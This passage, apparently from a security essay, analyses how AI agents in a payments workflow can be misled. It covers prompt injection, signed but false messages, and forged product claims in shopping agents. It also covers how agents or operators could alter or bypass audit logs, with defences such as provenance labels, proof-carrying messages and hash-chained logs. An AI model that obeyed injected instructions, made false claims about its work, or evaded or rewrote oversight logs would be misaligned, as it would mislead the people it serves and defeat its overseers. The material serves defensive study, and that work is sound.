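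The same problem arises with payments. Suppose the marketing department gets its own planner, which may spend up to $500 on advertising, while the accounts planner may spend up to $5,000 on supplies. The payments agent serves both, so it needs permission to pay $5,000 and to pay advertisers. Reducing either permission would stop legitimate payments. If the agent doesn't know whose order it is carrying out, the marketing planner can spend $5,000. Giving each planner its own payments agent would solve this for two departments, but becomes impractical with fifty, or when the requests come from other firms.

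The payments agent therefore needs hard-to-forge evidence of whom it is acting for. *Delegation Without Trust* makes this point about policy engines, programs that decide whether to allow each action. If an agent presents a forged or overly broad credential, even a correct decision "still authorizes the wrong principal".

How much of this a firm needs depends on how many people and agents can give orders. With one planner, a rule in the registry and limits on accounts and amounts would provide most of the protection, and a full chain would mainly add a record of which manager approved what. With several planners, sub-agents or outside firms, the registry rule can't show who is acting for whom, so a full chain becomes worthwhile. For large payments, Surapani and colleagues recommend asking a person for fresh approval. This works only if such requests are rare, because people who see too many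 start approving them without reading them.

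## Correctly signed messages that carry false or injected content

The main objection to signing is that it does nothing about the easiest attack on a system of agents, which is to send one of them an email containing a false statement or a hidden instruction. The argument goes like this:

1. A valid signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since.
2. An agent that has read injected text can still get its messages signed, because the text affects what the model writes but not the key or the code.
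3. So an order that the agent writes because of the injected text carries a valid signature.
4. The receiver accepts an order if the signature is valid, the order is fresh and the sender has permission to give it.
5. So the receiver accepts the injected order.

Suppose a supplier has correctly billed the firm $1,800 on invoice 4417. The supplier sends a second email saying the invoice used last year's prices and the right amount is $4,800. The email reader reports this accurately, and its software signs the report. The planner accepts the report and orders a payment of $4,800 to account X.

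The order passes every step at the verification gate. It is also within the planner's permissions, because $4,800 is below the $5,000 limit and account X is on the list of suppliers' accounts, so the payments agent pays $3,000 too much.

The argument's first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is the weak point, because a firm can make the receiver check more than the signature, the freshness and the sender's permissions. This leaves open what else the receiver should check and whether the extra check would catch a false amount.

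### A fall from 31% to 2.8%

One published result seems to contradict the objection. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that signing cut the success rate of prompt injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%.

Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents to analyse financial documents. An orchestrator divided up the work, a retrieval agent read company filings, and the others ran calculations, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. They wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 kinds of attack and reworked the ones that failed against the agents' system prompts. They ran the attacks on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest success rate among the three. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope.

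Four of the 14 kinds, with 200 texts in all, involved messages between agents. In response poisoning (36% success), an agent's answer contains instructions for the agent that receives it. In format mimicry (34%), the answer looks like a message from the system itself. In context pollution (28%), the answer is so long that it pushes the receiver's instructions out of its context. In delegation manipulation (26%), injected text makes an agent request work from agents it shouldn't use.

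The signing defence attached a signature to every message, along with a record of the agent that wrote it, the task and the earlier contributors. Receivers quarantined unsigned messages. Paul and Nandy also tested tool restrictions for each role, a monitor for unusual traffic, and a sanitiser that checks each message's format and length and looks for instructions in it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

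| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Sanitiser | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
| Tool restrictions | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Traffic monitor | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Signing alone reduced the rate to 2.8%. The sanitiser and the tool restrictions had no effect on attacks between agents when used on their own, and the monitor had a small effect. Adding all three to signing reduced the rate to 1.2%.

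Paul and Nandy don't say whether the injected messages had valid signatures, so it is unclear whether this answers the objection. Their attacker controls what the agents read but not the agents themselves, and they explain the result by saying that an attacker can't forge a signature by injecting instructions. That is true of text that an outsider inserts into the channel. But they define response poisoning as an attack by a compromised agent, which doesn't need to forge a signature because its own software signs what it sends.

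The test may have delivered the attacks as unsigned messages. If so, it shows only that signing stops outsiders who tamper with the channel, which is not disputed. The record of earlier contributors could also have stopped the attacks if receivers had refused messages based on an untrusted document, but Paul and Nandy describe no such rule.

Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Paul and Nandy say signing stopped every kind of attack between agents except context pollution. If context pollution still succeeded 28% of the time and the other kinds never did, the average would be 7%, not 2.8%. A rate of 2.8% is also impossible with 200 attempts, since five successes would be 2.5% and six would be 3%. Pooling all three models could produce it, however. The sanitiser limits message length to prevent context pollution, yet the rate with the sanitiser stays at exactly 31%. With all four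 defences on, the rates average 3.2% over the 14 kinds of attack, but the paper reports 4.2%.

These may be slips in a short paper, which Paul and Nandy presented at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference. But the 2.8% is good evidence only that signing keeps out messages from senders without a key, and is not evidence that signing limits the damage from an agent that has a key and has read a malicious email.

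The column for tool outputs is more relevant to the accounts department, because the reader gets its emails through a tool. Attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time, with or without signing. The sanitiser cut the rate to 9.5%, but it was tested against a fixed set of texts, and Paul and Nandy accept that attackers who adapt to the defences may succeed more often.

### When a report is all the receiver has

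An agent can also do harm by believing another agent that is wrong, even if it obeys no injected instruction. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested this with newer models in a chain of three agents. An attacker tried to persuade a worker agent of a wrong answer, and the worker then reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which combines other agents' findings. The aggregator saw neither the attacker's messages nor the source.

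The questions had two possible answers and were about short fictional passages, so no model could know the answer in advance. Wang and Mannby tried five aggregators, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 780 trials. With an honest worker, no aggregator gave a wrong answer. With a corrupted worker, the aggregators were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of trials, depending on the model. The attacker fooled the worker in 757 trials, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of them.

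The agents in these experiments didn't sign their messages, but signing would have made no difference, because the worker did write the report and nobody changed it on the way.

The aggregators' judgement was probably not at fault either. An agent that has only a wrong report about fictional people can't work out the right answer. The aggregators made no errors in 780 trials when Wang and Mannby also gave them the original passage, although the attacker still fooled the workers as often as before.

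Wang and Mannby then tested two commercial coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a strong model can hand work to a cheaper one. The models had to answer questions from files containing the genuine record and some forgeries. Each forgery had two flaws that a careful reader could notice. It was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

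When Opus 5 read the files itself in Claude Code, it accepted the most elaborate set of forgeries in 1 of 180 cases. It accepted them in 75 cases when it delegated the reading to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and saw only Haiku's reports, and in none when it delegated to another copy of Opus 5. Delegation was therefore harmful only when the reader was weaker. Repeated runs on the same fact disagreed 13% of the time, so the counts are approximate, but the difference between 1 and 75 is far too large to be noise.

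This happened partly because Haiku often left out the warning signs. Only 96 of its 180 reports mentioned the missing catalogue information, and Opus 5 still accepted the forgery in 21 of those. This is a concern for the accounts department because a firm may well choose a cheap model for the email reader, which has to process every incoming message.

Two simple precautions helped in a smaller test. Without them, the forgery succeeded in 15 of 40 cases. It succeeded in 3 when the cheaper model had to quote the original record, and in 1 when a verifier was told only that the files might be unreliable. The test was too small to show which precaution works better.

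Checking the original helps only if the original is true or the reader can tell that it's false. Another forgery, a simple notice of correction, fooled Opus 5 in 31 of 180 cases when it read the files itself. When Wang and Mannby removed the two flaws, the same notice fooled it in 175. In the accounts department, rereading the supplier's email would confirm the false amount of $4,800. The planner has to check the amount against a record the supplier can't write to, such as the firm's own purchase order.

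### A signed cart and an unsigned choice

In online shopping, researchers have tested injected content against a protocol that already relies heavily on signatures. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which comes from Google, lets agents buy things for people. As Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, explain, each purchase involves three signed documents called mandates:

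| Mandate | Who signs it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user | What the user wants, in free text, such as a model and size of running shoe |
| Cart | The merchant | The products, prices and payee |
| Payment | The user's wallet | The payment method for that cart |

Together the mandates show that the parties authorised the transaction and that nobody altered it, but none of them covers the agent's reasons for choosing a product. Merchants write the descriptions in the listings the agent chooses from, so a merchant can influence the choice without altering anything that is signed.

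Google's security document for AP2 says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. To limit the damage, AP2 relies on constraints in the mandates, such as a maximum amount or a list of allowed payees. But the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these constraints empty. The agent also looks up the user's payment methods before any cart exists, so there is no signed cart or payment to check the lookup against.

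Louck and colleagues put short texts in product descriptions and tested them on the small Gemini models that the sample agents use by default or are due to move to.

| What the merchant's text does | Success rate | Result with the proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 trials | The defence blocks it |
| Tells the agent to change the cart | 56% of 50 trials | The defence blocks it |
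| Claims that a cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | 73.3% of 90 trials | The user has to confirm the extra cost |

The rates for the two instructions come from the last of three rounds of rewording. In the first round, the same attacks succeeded in only 32% and 14% of trials, so the final rates apply to an attacker who has practised on an undefended system.

The factual claim is the hardest to deal with because it contains no instruction for a model to refuse. It worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Claude Opus 5 accepted it in only 1.2% of trials, often checking availability with the merchant or suggesting a third product instead. A protocol can't assume that every agent runs on a model that can resist the claim.

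How the claim reaches an assistant also affects whether the assistant follows it. When the researchers pasted the claim into a chat with Google's consumer assistant, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it followed the claim in all twelve. The reader's emails arrive by the riskier route, because an agent fetches them itself.

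The proposed defence, A-VIP, binds each step of a purchase to earlier records instead of judging the merchant's text. To look up a payment method, the agent can supply only its session number, not a customer's name, so it can't ask for somebody else's card. When the agent displays products, the system records each item, price and currency. It later rejects a signed cart if an item wasn't on display, the price has changed, the quantity is more than the user asked for or the total doesn't add up. It also checks that the payee is the merchant who displayed the product.

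These checks caught every kind of altered cart in the tests without rejecting a legitimate one. But they depend on an accurate record of the display, which Louck and colleagues assume an honest shopping agent makes. A merchant's text could mislead the model, so ordinary code should make the record rather than the model.

AP2's own constraints would also have stopped many of the changes to the cart. In a further test, an allowed-payee list blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a maximum amount blocked all 534 inflated prices. But the maximum let through all 597 carts with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed. To block those, the system needs the record of what was on display.

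Louck and colleagues tested these bindings on 68 carts corrupted by the false claim about the discontinued product. The bindings rejected none of them, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. As a fallback, A-VIP asks the user to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match, and this rule flagged all 68.

The fallback also interrupts legitimate purchases. In 24 cases where the more expensive product was the right choice, the rule required confirmation in all 16 without a stated budget and in none of the 8 with one. Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes the interruption without weakening the protection. That seems wrong, because the rule never requires confirmation when there is a budget. If a user sets a $200 budget, a merchant could move the agent from a $90 product to a $180 one without triggering a confirmation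 request.

The accounts department could use the same kind of binding by having ordinary code compare each order with the purchase order. This would catch the $4,800, because the purchase order is still for $1,800. But suppose the planner also chooses suppliers, and one of them falsely claims in an email that a cheaper rival has stopped making a part. The planner then places a new purchase order at the higher price, the invoice matches it, and the firm pays too much even though all the records agree.

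### Labels that follow the content

Binding needs an earlier record to compare with. Another approach tracks where content came from and limits what it can cause. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer between agents and their tools that attaches provenance labels. When a tool extracts text from an image or decodes hidden data, the layer marks the result as untrusted and protects the label with a MAC. Anything derived from that result inherits the label.

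The layer also keeps its own ledger, which the agents can't edit. The ledger records what each result depended on and which agents have received untrusted content. Before an agent takes a critical action, such as sending money or exporting secrets, the layer checks the ledger and blocks the action if it depends on untrusted content or if such content has entered the agent's context.

The tested design labels only decoded content, so the firm would have to add its mail tool to the list of untrusted sources. The supplier's email, the reader's report and the planner's context would then all count as untrusted, and the layer would block the $4,800 payment despite its valid signature.

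Yocam and colleagues tested 24 instructions hidden in the company logos of email signatures. All 24 attacks succeeded without a defence, 15 got past a keyword filter, and none got past the labelling layer. This last result follows almost directly from the design, because the layer blocks every critical action that depends on decoded content, regardless of what the content is. The study used one logo and one very small model, but the model's quality hardly affects the result with the labelling layer, because ordinary code decides what to block.

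A separate test shows why signed labels aren't enough on their own. A compromised agent, following an untrusted instruction, tried to export secrets. It presented a genuine "trusted" label obtained by reading an unrelated configuration file. A checker that looked only at the label allowed the export because the MAC was valid. The full system refused because the ledger showed that untrusted content had reached the agent.

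The labels show where content came from, but not whether it is true. One of the study's three legitimate tasks was an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The layer blocked it until a person or a policy cleared that particular number in an audited step. In the accounts department, every payment begins with an email, so every payment would need clearing. The label would show the person only that the amount came from outside the firm, which is also true of an honest invoice.

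Labels also fail when the layer misses a step. If the firm forgets to register a tool that decodes content, the layer labels the tool's output as trusted and the attack succeeds. If an agent rephrases an instruction and sends it through a channel the layer doesn't monitor, the instruction loses its label. And because the layer controls only actions, a false statement can still end up in a summary that a person reads and believes.

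### Claims that need evidence

Agents also make claims about their own work, such as "the manager approved this payment". *PCM* sets out the Proof-Carrying Message protocol, which requires evidence for such claims. An agent with its own key could sign a false claim, so a separate signing service holds all the keys. This service also records tool calls and approvals in a log that the agents can't write to.

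A message lists its claims along with any supporting records from that log. The receiver's software then gives each claim one of three results:

- *Proven*: a record made by someone other than the agent shows what the claim says.
- *Unproven*: there is no evidence, or only the agent's own report.
- *Failed*: the claim breaks the rules for its type, or its evidence is invalid or doesn't support it.

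Suppose the planner claims that the finance manager approved a payment. The receiver needs linked records of the proposed action, the request for approval and the manager's answer, and it must check that they concern this payment. In an early version of the protocol, receivers accepted the approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. The current version checks that the approval covers the request.

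The protocol also uses grants to limit what an agent may request. These grants work like the chain of delegation tokens from the manager to the payments agent. Code enforces the limits, so a model can't exceed a $2,000 limit even if a persuasive email leads it to request more.

*PCM* reports a test with 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, including false claims, forged evidence and widened grants. A receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643 of those 712. The full protocol accepted 10, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. A simulated receiver that checked AP2's mandates accepted 504, mainly because a mandate shows who authorised a purchase but not whether an agent's other claims are true.

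All 10 accepted lies relied on outdated evidence. In half of them, the agent cited software tests that had passed earlier, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. The protocol also rejected two honest messages out of 83.

A single author designed the protocol, wrote the software and built the benchmark. In the first run, the protocol accepted 23 of 687 lies, which led to several repairs. In the final run, it still accepted some lies and proved fewer than 99% of honest claims, so it missed two of its four targets. The results show that the protocol catches the kinds of lie its designer thought of, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop attackers who know the protocol and look for other kinds.

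The protocol can't establish that the supplier's price has gone up. It recognises only four types of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a particular web host, and that it wrote a particular file. A fifth type could prove that the email arrived, but not that its contents were true. The grant may not help either. If the manager has allowed payments of up to $5,000 to account X, an order for $4,800 is within the grant.

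The planner also chooses which records to disclose. It could prove that the manager approved the invoice on Monday and leave out a record from Tuesday showing that the invoice was in dispute. Anyone who steals the signing service's key can forge messages, grants and evidence.

The firm could require the manager to approve every payment individually. But if she approves $4,800 because the planner's summary mentions a price correction, the protocol will correctly mark her approval as proven. She can catch the overcharge only by looking at the purchase order, and a false change of bank details only by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had.

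## Logs that neither the agents nor their operator can quietly change

Suppose $1,800 went to account Y instead of account X, and the finance manager checks the log to find out how. It will help her only if whoever caused the payment couldn't also edit the log.

### Who writes, who stores and who checks

A log's independence depends on who writes the entries, who stores them and who checks that they are intact, and a log can be independent in one of these respects but not the others. For example, if a firm copies its log every night to a storage company whose systems nobody at the firm can access, the firm can't change last month's entries. But the firm's own software wrote those entries and could have left some out before sending the copy.

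| Record | Who writes it | Who stores it | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The agent's software | The operator | An intruder in the agent, or the operator |
| A gateway's log | A program that all the agents' messages must pass through | The operator | The operator, or an agent that finds a way round the gateway |
| A receipt from the bank | The bank | The firm, or a public log | The bank, alone or together with the operator |
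| An outside log | Usually the operator's gateway | Another organisation | Whoever submits the entries, by lying or leaving things out, or the log's keeper, by withholding entries |

The agent's own log is the weakest of these and probably the most common. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) observes that commercial monitoring tools collect their records from inside the agent's process, so the same code that misbehaves also writes the record. An attacker who can only steer the planner's model may not have direct access to that code, but could still alter the log file if the planner has a tool that edits files.

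A gateway solves this problem if the agents can't write to its log, but the operator still can. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), any append-only log that the operator runs may reveal tampering, but everyone still has to trust the operator. Only the bank's receipt and the outside log keep a record where the operator can't change it. An outsider on the channel can't alter signed entries on their way to an outside log, but can block them, so that the log shows less activity than took place.

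The joint guidance deals mainly with the agents rather than their operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend unified audit logs for all exchanges between agents, because fragmented logs make it hard to find out which agent caused an error. They also recommend isolating agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. In their scenario of the update agent that deletes the firewall logs, either the enclave or the human review would have preserved the evidence.

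None of this would stop an administrator, who may also be the person reviewing the deletion requests. The agencies recommend signatures for commands, but no cryptographic protection for the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tamper-evidence and makes the organisation that deploys the agents responsible for it. That is practical, since nobody else can install it, but operators then have to set up a log that they can't later change themselves.

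### A chain of four entries

Suppose the log of the payment has four entries:

- e₁: the reader reports invoice 4417, account X
- e₂: the planner orders $1,800 to account X
- e₃: the payments agent pays $1,800 to account Y
- e₄: the payments agent reports "paid"

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the logging program computes

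h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂), h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃), h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄).

Suppose someone changes e₂ so that the planner appears to have ordered the payment to account Y. Anyone who recomputes H(h₁ ‖ e₂) then gets a value different from the stored h₂. If the person who made the change also replaces h₂, h₃ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

But the culprit can recompute h₂, h₃ and h₄ in microseconds without knowing any secret, which produces a valid chain for a false history. A hash chain therefore detects accidental damage and tampering by people who can change one entry but not the rest. It doesn't detect tampering by anyone who can rewrite the whole file, unless somebody else has kept a copy of the original h₄. That 32-byte copy is enough to expose a change to any of the four entries.

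Cutting off the end is even easier. If the culprit deletes e₃ and e₄, the remaining two entries form a valid chain without any recomputing. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a system for screening AI agents' work in genetic design, explains that a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. The system's verifier can therefore take the latest hash and the number of entries from a separate source. In the current release, however, the same administrator controls both the log and the verifier, and could rewrite the log unnoticed. The developers acknowledge this and leave it to users to deposit the hash with a second party.

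Using a MAC in place of the plain hash makes the chain harder to recompute, because the culprit then needs the secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a chain on logs of ten entries. The researchers tampered with the logs in five ways, including deleting a middle entry and swapping the first two, and repeated each 100 times. The check caught all 500 attempts, but none of them removed entries from the end of the log, which a key doesn't prevent. The logging program also needs the key to write each new entry, so an intruder who takes over that machine will find the key there.

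### Protecting entries made before a break-in

The logging program can change its key after every entry to limit what an intruder can forge. It starts with a secret k₁, tags the first entry with MAC(k₁, e₁), uses a hash function H to compute the next key, k₂ = H(k₁), and deletes k₁. It then does the same with k₂ for the second entry, and so on. An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds only k₁₀₁. Computing k₁₀₀ from it would mean running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do, so the intruder can't produce a valid tag for a changed version of any of the first 100 entries.

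Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity in the late 1990s, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed audit logs with the same aim around the same time. To check the log, an auditor needs a copy of k₁ that is stored away from the logging machine, and can compute all the later keys from that copy.

The intruder can still write whatever he likes from entry 101 onwards. He can also delete the most recent entries and claim that the log stopped there, unless the auditor knows how many to expect. Forward integrity also assumes that the attacker arrives after logging has begun, but the operator was there from the start. An administrator who set up the log may have kept k₁ and could use it to rewrite the log from the first entry. The firm could have the auditor choose k₁ and load it into the machine, but the auditor would still have to trust that the machine deletes its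 old keys.

### Proving one entry out of eight

A hash chain is also awkward to show to outsiders. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain, the firm has to hand over every later entry too, and most of those concern other suppliers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. With eight entries, the logging program first hashes each one, so that a₁ = H(e₁) and so on up to a₈. It then hashes neighbouring pairs, level by level, until a single value r, the root, remains:

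```
                    r
            c₁              c₂
        b₁      b₂      b₃      b₄
      a₁  a₂  a₃  a₄  a₅  a₆  a₇  a₈
```

Here b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), c₁ = H(b₁ ‖ b₂) and r = H(c₁ ‖ c₂). Suppose an auditor already has r and wants proof that e₃, the payment to account Y, is in the log. The firm sends e₃ and three hashes: a₄, b₁ and c₂. The auditor then computes:

1. a₃ = H(e₃)
2. b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄)
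3. c₁ = H(b₁ ‖ b₂)
4. H(c₁ ‖ c₂), which must equal r.

The proof takes 96 bytes and doesn't disclose the text of the other seven entries. For a log of a million entries, the firm would send only twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

An auditor can also use the tree to check that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, and the auditor wrote down its root, c₁. Today the auditor asks for c₂ and computes H(c₁ ‖ c₂). If the result equals today's root, the first four entries have not changed. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Crosby and Wallach with efficient versions of both proofs, and names Certificate Transparency as the system that brought such logs to internet scale. Certificate Transparency is a public record of websites' TLS certificates, where anyone can look for ones that an authority should not have issued.

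### When two people see two different logs

An operator who can't alter a log may still keep two versions and give them to different readers. For example, the bank's version could show the planner ordering a payment to account X, while the auditor's shows a payment to account Y. Each version has a valid chain and a valid tree, so neither reader notices anything wrong. This is called a fork, and the readers can detect it only by comparing the roots of their trees.

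An anchor lets them do so without talking to each other. The firm deposits each root with an outside party, and both readers check their copy against the deposited one. A timestamping authority signs a digest together with the time, which proves that a log existed by then. But it will sign any digest it receives, so the operator could get timestamps for both logs. To stop a fork, the firm has to anchor its roots where both readers see the same list, with only one root for each period.

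Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only if given proof that the new log extends the old one. Suppose readers accept a root only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If readers require four of five, at least three would have to sign both. The witnesses handle only hashes, so they learn nothing about the firm's payments.

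### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchors in a log designed for agents. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight fields. In the accounts department, the entry for the payment might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposes paying $1,800 to account X |
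| Policy evaluation | Spending rule, version 3: allowed |
| Human approval | Finance manager, 08:55, with the text she saw |
| Execution | The exact request sent to the bank |
| Effects | The bank's reply |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the documents and tool results used, and whether this was a test or live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The planner's identity, the matching entry in the planner's log, and the limits it set |

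Recording the model's intent separately from the execution would reveal whether a program changed the account after the model chose it. The recorder omits the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and providers may forbid customers from storing it.

The recorder chains the entries and, after every 100, builds a Merkle tree with root M. It then joins each batch to the one before by computing R₂ = H(M₂ ‖ R₁), R₃ = H(M₃ ‖ R₂) and so on. It anchors each R on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain and that no single party can rewrite. A missing batch would leave a visible gap. The blockchain holds only the 32-byte R and a link to the previous one. The firm keeps the full entries and encrypts each with a separate key, so it can give an auditor the keys to, for example, only three entries out of a thousand. This limited disclosure works when the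 firm cooperates, but a court that obtained the key to a whole batch could read every entry in it.

The researchers tested the design mainly on synthetic workloads, in which a program imitates an agent making as many as 10,000 tool calls. They added one layer at a time and tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

| Layers | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Forks caught |
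|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but those totals include the 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes that a plain log already takes. The protection itself adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. About one event in a hundred takes some 30 milliseconds because the recorder is preparing an anchor, which a live system could do in the background. In a replay of 38 real events from coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds. All these delays are tiny compared with a call to a language model, and 100,000 events of 512 bytes take up about 51 megabytes. The agencies'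 warning about the size of agent logs concerns long reasoning chains and repeated context, which take up far more space than hashes.

The hash chain missed changes at one position in ten, the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. It caught changes at the other nine only because the simulated attacker didn't recompute the chain. Recomputing everything from the altered entry onwards creates a fork, and the table shows that only anchoring caught forks. The last column is therefore the relevant one for tampering by an operator, while the 90% and 100% in the column before it apply only to an intruder who doesn't recompute the chain.

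Anchoring can cost little, depending on the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 100 transactions on a test network and calculated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. An intruder can rewrite a batch until the recorder anchors it. At the researchers' assumed rate of one event per second, a batch fills in 100 seconds. An accounts department that logs 1,000 events a day would wait more than two hours for each batch to fill, so it would do better to anchor every few minutes, however many events have accumulated.

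A firm may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If two firms have agreed on an auditor, a transparency log (a public Merkle log of the Certificate Transparency kind) or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. The blockchain's advantage is that firms in a dispute needn't have agreed on an auditor beforehand. They still need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or the operator could anchor a second history under another account. The researchers compared the alternatives without measuring any of them.

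They also tested how easily an investigator can search the log. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search of the plain log for checks by the safety rules returned 79 matches, only one of which was right. A search for whether another agent had delegated the harmful action returned all 13 delegation events. Searches on the eight fields found exactly the right entry each time. A log with the fields but no hash chain did equally well, so the benefit comes from the fields rather than the cryptography. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so real investigators may get less exact results.

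### Receipts from the service that received the call

The Agent Flight Recorder runs on the operator's side, so anyone reading the log has to trust the operator to have recorded events correctly in the first place. Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the called service write the record. When the payments agent calls the bank, it presents an authorisation token that contains the firm's public encryption key. The bank then:

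1. checks the token's signature,
2. makes or refuses the payment,
3. writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply,
4. encrypts the receipt with the firm's key, signs it with its own, and sends it to a public log with witnesses.

The firm later looks up all receipts for that token, checks the bank's signatures and decrypts the contents. The encryption key must be inside the signed token. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could give the bank a different key, and the firm could not read the receipts.

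A receipt would settle part of the dispute about account Y. If somebody edits the firm's copy of the request, its hash no longer matches the one the bank signed. But the receipt doesn't show which account the bank was told to pay unless the bank adds that in an optional field.

Figuera designed Sello for owners whose agents run on somebody else's machines. In the accounts department, the owner and the operator are the same firm. The receipts can then protect the finance manager against a dishonest administrator, as long as she holds the decryption key and he doesn't. Receipts that the firm's own agents sign for one another wouldn't protect her, because the administrator may be able to use all their keys.

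Each receipt is 467 bytes long, however large the request was. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Figuera estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The tests used an imitation log on the same machine, so these times don't include submitting a receipt to a real log. The bank could, however, reply to the agent first and submit the receipt afterwards.

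Figuera acknowledges gaps in Sello. If the agent calls no service, or only services that issue no receipts, the owner finds an empty log and can't tell whether the agent was idle. A bank that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt, or a second receipt for a payment it made only once. Sello merges receipts that are identical down to the second, but the bank writes the time itself, so it could get past that rule by changing the time by one second. The public log may return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten will pass every check. The existing log that Sello uses may not support searching by token.

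The largest gap is that no service issues these receipts, and Figuera doesn't expect any to start without a legal requirement or a commercial reason. A bank has less to change than most services because it already sends its customers statements.

In his comparison, none of seven rival systems has all of Sello's main features. In most of them, the agent or the operator's infrastructure signs the record, which leaves the operator in control. But he did the scoring himself, and it seems too harsh in one case. He marks Signet, a tool for MCP servers, as lacking signatures by the receiving service, although he also writes that in Signet the server signs its responses with its own key.

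### Logs shared between organisations

When the supplier has an agent too, neither firm can see the whole exchange. Suppose the planner's log shows that the supplier's agent agreed to $1,800, and the supplier's log shows $2,100. Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when nobody can join the two sides' records. Their August 2026 framework proposes three controls for organisations that have agreed on common rules:

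- a shared identity system, so that each firm can check whom the other's agents act for
- a shared, tamper-evident log that no participant can alter unnoticed
- a signature by each participant on the records of its own agents' actions.

According to the framework, a signed record "does not prove the action happened". It only commits the firm that signed it to that version of events. This is still useful, because a firm that has signed "our agent agreed to $1,800" can't later produce a different record without contradicting itself. If the agents also sign their messages, the planner can show the supplier's signature on the price.

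The delegation field in the Agent Flight Recorder can link the two firms' logs. When one firm's agent delegates a task to the other's, the receiving firm's entry contains the hash of the matching entry in the requesting firm's log. An auditor can use the hash to trace the instruction back to the requesting firm's log and notice if the entry there is missing. The requesting firm's entry has no matching link to the receiving firm's log, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether the receiving firm left out its own entry.

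It is less clear who would run the shared log. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents, responsible for keeping trails coherent across organisations. In a marketplace, that could be the owner. Two firms whose agents deal with each other directly have no such operator, so they would have to choose a third party or fall back on a public anchor.

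### Events that nobody recorded

All the methods in this section show that nobody has changed the entries in a log, but not that the log contains everything that happened. If the payments agent sends $1,800 to account Y through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log has no entry for the payment, yet the chain, the tree and the anchors all pass verification. The same happens if an operator drops an event before it enters the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly say that completeness isn't a goal of their system.

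Numbered, signed messages make it a little easier to detect omissions. If the log contains the planner's messages 52 and 54 to the payments agent but not 53, an auditor can ask for the missing message. But an operator who can use the planner's key can renumber the remaining messages and sign them again before anchoring them.

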